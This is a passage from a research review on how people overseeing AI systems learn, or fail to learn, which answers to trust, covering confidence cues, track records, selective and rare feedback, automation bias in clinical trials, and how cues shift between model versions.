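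A confident right answer has nearly the opposite effect. With learning rates of 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w, baseline trust hardly moves, but w rises to about 0.72. An answer with 10% confidence then seems 29% likely to be right instead of 36%, so the participant trusts unconfident answers less after seeing a confident one succeed. By the end of the session, average b in this version had fallen to −1.9 and average w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. Those averages imply that people accepted answers once the score passed about 66%, a little below the ideal cut-off of 75%.

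The model matched participants' individual judgements 75% of the time. But Li and Steyvers did not compare it with other models, and a participant who moved a cut-off up or down after each mistake might behave in much the same way.

In the model, the people who failed with the reversed AI started with a positive w on average and finished at 0.01, while the learners reached −2.15. The non-learners had therefore stopped trusting high confidence but had not come to distrust it. An overseer who began by trusting long answers and ended by ignoring length would be in the same position. Ignoring a misleading cue is better than trusting it, but it leaves all the information in the cue unused.

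### A much stronger cue than most

Li and Steyvers set the scores of right and wrong answers far apart to make learning easier. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 97% of the time, and the score's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was above 0.99. Participants also knew where to look, because the only useful information on the screen was a single number.

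Few cues in AI answers are this strong. If the experiment had used hedges as weak as those Sadi and colleagues measured, a participant who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would have been correct about 57% of the time. Over 50 trials, that is three or four more correct judgements than guessing would give, a difference that luck alone often produces.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn to use a clear numerical score, even a badly scaled one, but it gives little reason to expect them to learn from hedges in the same way.

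### A run of confident errors

A system's confidence can also stop being informative for a while and then recover. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, using a simulated AI that answered 60 questions. They made up the questions' premises so that participants could neither know the answers nor look them up. Participants saw each answer with a confidence score, judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned whether the answer was right.

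The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. One group saw only answers like these. For another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly, with confidence between 70% and 100%, then returned to normal.

Those five errors had a lasting effect. Participants who saw them bet an average of 5 cents and made correct judgements 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence, which lowered bets less. However, these two groups earned similar amounts after the unusual answers, about 4.0 cents a question for participants who had seen confident errors and 4.2 cents for those who had seen unconfident right answers, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

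Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but a low bet more directly shows that a person doubts their own ability to tell whether the AI is right. Participants bet on their own judgement, so someone who was sure an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents.

In a comparison of different numbers of confident errors, participants who had seen five were right 90% of the time after question 40, compared with 92% for the control group. However, they were still betting only 5.3 cents, while the control group bet 6.8. They could apparently read the scores almost as well as before, but had not regained the confidence to act on them. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the pattern is uneven, with accuracy of 82% after three errors and 84% after nine.

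The caution may also have been reasonable. By question 15, a third of the answers these participants had seen were confident errors, and they had no indication that the system had since returned to normal. An overseer who stays careful for a while after such a run loses some efficiency but would be much better protected if the errors came back.

### Learning an assistant's track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is from its record. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an AI model, and the researchers told it which of the two answers to argue for. In the first four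 discussions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant.

The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, is the most informative because Jones and colleagues randomly chose who received feedback. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching to the assistant's answer was always a mistake. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

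| | Switched to the wrong answer after a helpful record | Switched to the wrong answer after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation relied on the helpful assistant far more than on the unhelpful one. People who did not learn it relied on the two at similar rates, and the difference (38% versus 48%) could easily be due to chance. The pattern was the same for the bare hints, though people relied on them less. Jones and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people learned how valid a cue the assistant's recommendation was, and did not need to build rapport with the assistant.

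The participants in the 67%, however, gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain of, because the assistant had been right four times in a row. Only 38% of people with the same assistant and no feedback did so. A good record is a sound reason to rely on a system more, but it does not help anyone notice that the next answer is wrong, and here feedback showing such a record seems to have made over-reliance worse.

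The first experiment shows more directly that people had not learned to pick out errors. All 123 participants received feedback. They felt unsure about the fifth question, and the assistant's answer to it was right for about half of them. Participants switched to that answer 95% of the time after a helpful record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after an unhelpful one. Across the three groups, they accepted 76% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. In signal detection terms, the record changed their criterion (c), but there is no sign of sensitivity (d′).

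The 61% is also strikingly high. When a question has only two possible answers, an assistant that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right, because the other answer must be correct. Four errors out of four don't prove that an assistant is always wrong, but they give participants little reason to accept its answer. In the second experiment, which repeated the procedure without feedback, participants switched about 90% of the time regardless of the assistant's record.

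People without feedback noticed some of the false arguments. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With bare hints, the rates were 25% and 32%, so something in the conversation must have helped people recognize the wrong answers. Yet resisting several false arguments did not make participants warier on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

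The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. On the fifth question, participants accepted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if its record was entirely correct, compared with 55% if its record was mixed. The difference was much smaller for human advisers, whose answers were accepted 51% and 45% of the time. Trust in GPT-5 was high from the start. When participants disagreed with it on the first question, they gave in 83% of the time, so feedback could lower trust more than it could raise it.

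These were short experiments with extreme records, and participants earned nothing for being right. The assistants were also instructed to persuade. A system without that instruction may argue less skilfully for its wrong answers, which would give an overseer more signs of error to notice.

### When errors come and how fast beliefs change

The order of a system's errors would not matter to someone who kept an accurate count of them. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether order matters with 364 people playing a military operator or a social media moderator. Each watched a classifier label 14 images. For most participants, the classifier made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, on the first image, the last, or one in between.

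Freel and colleagues report that trust depended on when the error came and how severe it was, not simply on accuracy. They warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging a system's outputs to end on a success. Because participants rated their trust only once, at the end, the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Freel and colleagues also review earlier experiments with robots, which gave conflicting results on whether early or late errors harm trust more.

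*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one answer to the next. The 240 participants did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in random order, with the same simulated AI. On each trial, they either answered alone or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

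Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and is as confident in that estimate as if it were based on nine earlier answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate by 70/10 = 7 points. A typical participant would have lowered it by about 3.6 points.

To calculate the Bayesian step, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each person held their initial view, so they asked participants beforehand what they would believe after a right answer and after a wrong one. Many of the replies were inconsistent, so the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the belief changes. Looser rules for handling these replies gave almost the same result (47% to 49% of the Bayesian step, compared with 52%), so the finding is fairly trustworthy. An overseer who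 updates this slowly and starts with the wrong idea of a system's error rate needs considerably more feedback to correct it than a Bayesian would.

### From one task to another

The AI in this experiment was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions, so doing well on one task didn't mean it would do well on the next. Participants still carried their beliefs over. For each additional 10 points in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis, it was 4.3 points higher.

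Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of trust from one task to another as irrational. That seems too strict when people know they are dealing with a single system, because a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and people have no better evidence when they start a new task. Carry-over is mainly harmful when people also update slowly. An overseer who has just seen a system do well on picture questions starts grammar checking with too much trust in it, then loses that trust half as fast as the evidence warrants.

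Dhuliawala and colleagues found that distrust also spreads from one type of question to another. They mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets afterwards fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants had noticed which type the errors came from, since bets fell more there, but bets on the other type still fell by more than half as much.

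These results suggest that people only partly learn which topics a system fails on. However, the labels in both experiments were clear, whereas an overseer would often have to work out which kinds of question belong together.

### Experts choosing between explanations

All these experiments simplified the answers, scripted them or told the assistant which side to take. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead watched people use various real AI systems in a contest they cared about. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. Other participants had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

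Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 team responses to 420 bonus questions. A team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two agents before giving a final one. Each agent's answer came with a confidence score and a short explanation. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

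The teams also improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing an overseer learning to judge real AI answers. It is harder to say what the players had learned, because each round had a different theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, and teams picked new agents before each one. They became fairly good at picking agents. At the in-person tournament, the agents that teams chose early also tended to score more points (a rank correlation of 0.76). By the later rounds, teams may simply have known which agents to trust. The starting figure is also well below the 50% expected from choosing at random, so some of the rise may be recovery from an unusually bad start.

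The players' conversations give some idea of how they chose. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reason for each revised answer. In 307 cases, the two agents had not agreed on the answer the team adopted and a right answer was available.

| Main reason for the choice | Share of choices | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
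| No clear reason | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An agent's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Three quarters of the time, then, players were checking the content against what they knew. Their knowledge of trivia can hardly have grown much in a two-hour session, so that alone does not explain the improvement, though they may have got better at applying what they knew to the agents' explanations. Unlike in the dot experiment, stated confidence was of little use. The agents' builders produced the scores in different ways, so 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. But the last two rows cover only about a dozen choices each.

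An agent's agreement often misled teams when they had the wrong answer and the other agent gave the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these 31 cases, compared with 2.0% of all other cases where a team was wrong and a right answer was on offer.

### What experts noticed and what mattered

Gor and colleagues also compared cue validity with cue use. They measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent was right (validity) and how well it predicted which of two explanations a team chose (use).

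Four features stood out as predictors of correctness: how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question (76% of cases predicted correctly), how much it cited specific clues in the question as evidence (74%), how much knowledge of the subject it showed (74%) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The best predictors of the teams' choices were whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), how similar it was in meaning to the question (66%) and how many words it shared with the question (63%), but these three predicted correctness poorly. Only the use of specific clues as evidence ranked near the top for predicting both correctness and the teams' choices.

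The analysis is correlational and takes one feature at a time, so it cannot show that quotation marks themselves made even experts more likely to trust an answer. An explanation that quotes the question often also cites its clues, and the players may have responded to the clues. Agents also had their own writing habits, so if a team had learned to trust an agent that often quoted, the team would appear to trust quotations. And with 57 features, about three would be statistically significant at the usual threshold by chance even if none of them mattered.

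GPT-4o rated all four strong predictors of correctness after reading each explanation, and an overseer would have to do the same, so they are not surface cues either. GPT-4o may also have known many of the answers, in which case its rating of an explanation's "understanding" would partly reflect whether it thought the answer was right. The 76% figure is also less impressive because the agents were right 59.4% of the time, so someone who called every answer right would have scored about 59%.

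Gor and colleagues combined all the rounds in this analysis, so it shows what players relied on across the tournament, but not whether they relied less on quotation marks, or more on evidence, as they gained experience.

### Has anyone tested several text cues at once?

The clearest evidence is that people learn from outcome feedback how far to rely on a system overall, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The evidence that they learn which topics a system fails on is weaker. The good evidence that they learn to use features of a single answer comes from experiments with numerical confidence scores, and those scores separated right answers from wrong ones far better than most text cues do.

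None of the studies described here tests whether people learn several text cues at once. To test this, researchers could show people AI answers on the same topic that vary in length, hedging and citations, and tell them after each judgement whether the answer was right. They could then measure whether the weight people put on each cue moves closer to its true validity. Older experiments on cue learning did much of this with other materials, but the cues in AI text are weaker and overlap more than most of the cues in those experiments.

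Gor and colleagues have released their data from the trivia tournaments, which could provide a first look. Someone could model how several explanation features together predict the teams' choices, separately for early and late rounds, controlling for which agent wrote each explanation. With only about 300 informative choices, this analysis would probably detect a large change in what players relied on but could easily miss a small one.

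## Why does everyday oversight teach less than an experiment?

Participants in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment saw many errors and found out immediately whether each answer was correct. Overseers at work find this out mainly for the answers they check. They may check many answers before finding an error, and the AI's good record gives them a reason to stop checking.

### Feedback mostly on suspicious answers

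Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are fluent and 200 are clumsy. A fifth of each kind are wrong, so fluency does not predict error. An overseer who distrusts clumsy writing checks 160 of the clumsy answers and only 40 of the fluent ones, chosen at random within each kind. Assume that a check always reveals whether an answer is wrong.

| | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 |
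| Wrong answers | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Answers checked | 40 | 160 |
| Errors found | 8 | 32 |
| Error rate among checked answers | 20% | 20% |
| Apparent error rate if unchecked answers count as right | 1% | 16% |

Of the 40 errors the overseer finds, 32 are in clumsy answers, so anyone who thinks back over them will mostly remember clumsy writing and may conclude that the suspicion of clumsy answers was justified. Only an overseer who also remembers the answers that passed can see from the error rates among checked answers that it was not. An even easier mistake is to assume that an unchecked answer was right because it caused no trouble. Clumsy answers then seem 16 times as likely to be wrong as fluent ones, and the overseer never hears about 152 errors in fluent answers.

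Real overseers don't pick answers at random within each kind. They might check a fluent answer because a date looked odd, and answers like that are wrong more often than most. Someone who counted only the checked answers would then think fluent answers were less reliable than they are. Selective checking can make a cue look either more or less predictive of error than it is.

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth observed in 1978 that an employer can stay confident in a poor selection method because it sees how the applicants it hires perform, but not how those it rejects would have performed. Overseers, by contrast, learn least about the answers they accept.

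Selective feedback does not always impair learning. In a 2007 study, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found that people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse than people who saw every outcome. Participants seemed to fill in the missing outcomes with what they expected. That works if their expectations are about right, but an overseer who wrongly expects fluent answers to be correct would also assume that the fluent answers they never checked were correct.

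Hogarth later called the two kinds of situation "kind" and "wicked" domains. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a kind domain gives accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one feedback is absent or biased. His example of a kind domain is weather forecasting, where everyone can see the next day's weather whatever the forecaster predicted. With an AI's answer, overseers often don't find out whether it was right unless someone checks.

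Some errors are noticed without a deliberate check, but these are not a representative sample either. Organisations named in KPMG's report could recognise false claims about themselves, but people don't usually write in to confirm that a case study was accurate, and an error about a company that never reads the report may go unnoticed.

A check can also miss an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes trying to verify an answer from finding the error. If an overseer opens the citation for an unsupported claim, sees that the page is on the right topic and moves on, they remember the claim as confirmed. This feedback may be worse than none, because it strengthens their trust in a cue that has just failed.

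Even complete feedback helps only people who look at it. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, examined eye-tracking data from six sets of experiments in which people learned to sort objects into categories. Participants paid more attention to the object after a mistake, but they increasingly skipped the feedback as the sessions went on. Skipping feedback does little harm once someone has mastered a fixed set of categories, but it would do more harm with a weak cue, which takes many more trials to learn.

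### Errors too rare to learn from

Laboratory studies usually make AI errors common so that participants see plenty of them, but errors can be much rarer at work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44.

Hedging is an example of how this affects learning. Suppose a system hedges as often as the models Sadi and colleagues tested, on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but is wrong only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, about 12 are hedged and wrong, 105 hedged and right, 38 unhedged and wrong, and 845 unhedged and right. Hedged answers are then wrong about 10.5% of the time, compared with about 4.3% for unhedged ones.

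So hedged answers are still more than twice as likely to be wrong. But in the first 100 answers, the overseer can expect only about one error among the 12 hedged answers and four among the 88 unhedged ones. There is a 29% chance that none of the hedged answers will be wrong, and then hedging will look like a sign that an answer is right.

How many answers would someone have to check to detect the difference reliably? Let p be the overall error rate, h the share of answers with a hedge, and p₁ and p₂ the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of finding the difference, the number is approximately

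N = [1.96·√(p(1−p) / (h(1−h))) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁)/h + p₂(1−p₂)/(1−h))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p = 0.05, h = 0.118, p₁ = 0.105 and p₂ = 0.043, this comes to about 1,140 checked answers, compared with roughly 240 at the original study's error rate.

The first figure depends on the choice of test. The formula is for the standard test, which estimates random variation as if hedged and unhedged answers had the same error rate. Another common test estimates the variation separately for each group and needs about 1,700 answers at the lower error rate and 230 at the higher one. Both calculations assume that the overseer checks answers at random, judges each one correctly, and records every result accurately.

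Checking 1,140 answers at two minutes each takes 38 hours. The answers contain only about 57 errors, compared with about 107 in the smaller sample from the less accurate system. The overseer therefore needs fewer errors to detect the pattern, but has to check far more correct answers to find them.

Someone who already suspects that hedging matters would need only about 550 checks if they checked equal numbers of hedged and unhedged answers, although the system would have to produce around 2,300 answers to supply the hedged half. An overseer who doesn't yet know which feature to look at cannot select answers this way.

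When errors are rare, overseers can still learn strong cues, but not weak ones such as hedges. Althoubi found that output length had an AUROC of at least 0.757 on open-ended maths. At a 5% error rate, detecting a cue with an AUROC of 0.757 takes about 170 checked answers, only eight or nine of them wrong, assuming the cue's values for right and wrong answers each follow a normal curve with the same spread.

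People can start to act on a cue after two or three striking examples, without waiting for statistical evidence. But at these error rates, they will often adopt a cue that doesn't predict error or drop one that does.

Rare errors are also easier to overlook. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later studied simulated airport X-rays and attributed such misses mainly to a shift in criterion, meaning that people who seldom find a target become more reluctant to report one. Reading an AI answer is a different task, and these experiments do not measure how large the effect would be there. If it carries over at all, an overseer of an accurate system would encounter fewer errors and miss a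 larger share of them.

### Following the aid instead of checking

An overseer who checks answers from a system with a 5% error rate finds, on average, one error in every 20 checks. The other 19 seem like a waste of time, so it is natural to check less. But an overseer who follows the AI without checking, a pattern known as automation bias, gets no feedback.

Psychologists studied this bias long before language models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red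 or their aircraft passed a marked point.

Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

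These students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar amount. They had learned that it made mistakes, but that did not lead them to look at the gauges at the right moments. The correct information was on the same screen throughout, so they missed feedback they could have gotten with a glance.

Students who had the aid performed better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. An employer who looked only at the total would be right to keep the aid, but its users would still learn very little about when it fails.

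In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They attributed the bias largely to people monitoring automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment.

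### Trials with language models

Doctors have since taken part in similar tests with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases.

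Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If all of the loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

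However, the comparison group received good advice instead of none, so part of the gap could be help that the physicians with flawed advice missed out on, rather than harm from being misled. The trial shows that the 20 hours of training had not removed the damage, but it cannot show whether the training had reduced it, because it included no untrained physicians.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice, although the confidence interval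 ran from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. But it suggests that physicians who had not worked out for themselves which advice to doubt could use a cue supplied by someone else, which is some evidence against the view that nothing can prevent automation bias.

The size of the bias varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it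 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

Two recent pathology studies found much less of it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the rate of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors worse. In the lung pathology trial, 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, or one for every ten readings in which the AI was wrong.

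These studies define the bias differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Differences in how hard the answers were to check may also explain some of the spread. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to corroborate. If so, overseers will get the least feedback on hard-to-check answers, where they have the most to learn.

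### How often do people check?

People say they often check AI answers. In a survey for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of respondents said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Respondents to another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), gave more moderate answers. They rated how often they double-check at 3.41 on average, a little above the midpoint of the scale, and neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

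Records of behaviour suggest much less checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to classify what users did in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations overall, with a rate of 5.5% when Claude had produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, and 9.2% otherwise. Anthropic suggests that finished-looking work may seem not to need checking, which would mean users were trusting a surface cue. But it also notes that users may have tested their apps or documents elsewhere, or been doing work in which facts mattered less.

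The 8.7% underestimates how much users check, because Anthropic could see only what they typed to Claude and not, for example, whether they looked up a claim in another browser tab. Many conversations also contain no fact worth checking. On the other hand, the sample left out quick exchanges, and Anthropic thinks the users in it are more likely than most to be comfortable with AI.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and observed whether they clicked on the references, without mentioning the references to them. Judging accuracy was the students' only task, yet even with ChatGPT, where engagement was highest, they pointed at references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. The sample is very small, but the figures resemble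 those from the larger experiments by Kim and Ding and their colleagues.

The most informative study, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was wrong about half the time. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited outside the chat.

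Whether participants checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. This differs from the earlier table, which assumed that an overseer decides answer by answer whether to check. People who check everything get complete feedback and could learn cues about as well as participants in an experiment, but the people who most need to learn them check nothing and so learn nothing from experience.

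Checking did not guarantee that participants found the right answer either. Visiting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. That may be partly because Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could easily have seemed to confirm the error. The chatbot's own links also made up only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited.

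The less often overseers check, the more answers they need to receive to reach the same sample size. With a system that has a 5% error rate, an overseer who checks one answer in ten at random would have to receive about 11,000 answers to make the 1,140 checks in the sample-size calculation. Few people will use a single system for that long before its maker replaces it. Practicing with planted errors is one way to shorten the wait.

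### When people resist the AI

Overseers also reject good answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped physicians, but with its help they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The physicians in these trials must have left some good advice unused. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but sometimes ignored the AI when it was right.

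Under-reliance can also perpetuate itself. An overseer who rejects an answer without checking it never finds out that it was right, so they have no reason to become less suspicious. The same would happen to someone who threw away every clumsy answer in the earlier table.

The best evidence of experts spotting errors unaided comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. After each first answer, they saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

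Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases when they were wrong and CORA was right, and gave up their own answer in 35.4% of cases when they were right and CORA was wrong. They were nearly twice as likely to follow good advice as bad, and the procedure did not depend on telling them which answers were correct. They could do this because they knew the subject well enough to notice when an answer contradicted established knowledge, which in effect gave them their own feedback.

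Physicians' ratings of the sources also helped predict errors. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the sources for each of 192 questions and took the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% of questions where none did. These figures imply that 13 of CORA's 24 errors and 25 of its 168 right answers had no supporting source, for an AUROC of about 0.70. This is much better than the 0.56 for hedges, but the study required the physicians to read and rate every source, which few people would do at work.

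Most of the remaining 11 errors would be hard to learn from. When CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already changing their minds may have been more inclined to see support. But the physicians in those 15 cases had read the evidence, and without outcome feedback they would remember these cases as their own errors that the AI had corrected.

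## Do learned cues stay valid when the model changes?

A learned cue reflects how one system behaved over one period. Developers release new models every few months, and many people work with several models at once. The nurses in Peterson, Hammond and Summers' experiment were slow to relearn how much weight to give each cue, even though they saw the right answer after every trial. Overseers seldom get such feedback, so they could keep using an outdated cue for a long time.

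Suppose, as in the earlier invented table, that a system gets 200 of every 1,000 answers wrong and hedges on 120 of the wrong answers and 200 of the right ones. An overseer who checks only the hedged answers finds 120 errors and misses 80. A new version gets 100 answers wrong but hedges on 10 of those and 45 of the right ones. An overseer who follows the same rule now misses 90 errors, up from 80, even though the system makes fewer.

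The overseer also makes far fewer checks, 55 instead of 320. Using the other 265 checks on randomly chosen unhedged answers would find about 25 more errors and leave about 65 undetected. The new version is therefore an improvement for anyone who notices that hedges have become rare and changes the rule.

### The same cue in different models

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) measured how often five models point out a problem when they are wrong. They used 2,600 maths problems with no proper answer, including one that described rows of minus six crayons each and asked how many crayons there were. They counted a response as correct if it declined to give a number. All five models often gave a number anyway, though some of these wrong answers also mentioned a problem with the question.

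| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that mentioned the problem | Wrong with no warning, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 69.7% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 60.4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 82% | 53.3% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 47.4% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 42.2% | 32% |

Phi-4 was wrong least often but also gave the fewest warnings when it was wrong. Someone who switched from Claude to Phi-4 and kept trusting answers that came without a warning would see nearly twice as many unflagged errors on questions like these.

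The percentages for warnings are rough. A simple classifier, trained on 100 hand-labelled answers, labelled which answers mentioned the problem and was right about 75% of the time. If its mistakes were spread evenly across all models and both kinds of answer, the true range would be wider, from about 34% to 89%. But the classifier relied only on which words appeared, and Claude's wording was distinctive enough for a similar classifier to identify its answers with few mistakes. Some of the gap between models could come from their phrasing. Lachenmaier and her co-authors also counted warnings only in wrong answers, so the percentages are hit rates, and a model that flagged a problem in every question would have scored 100%.

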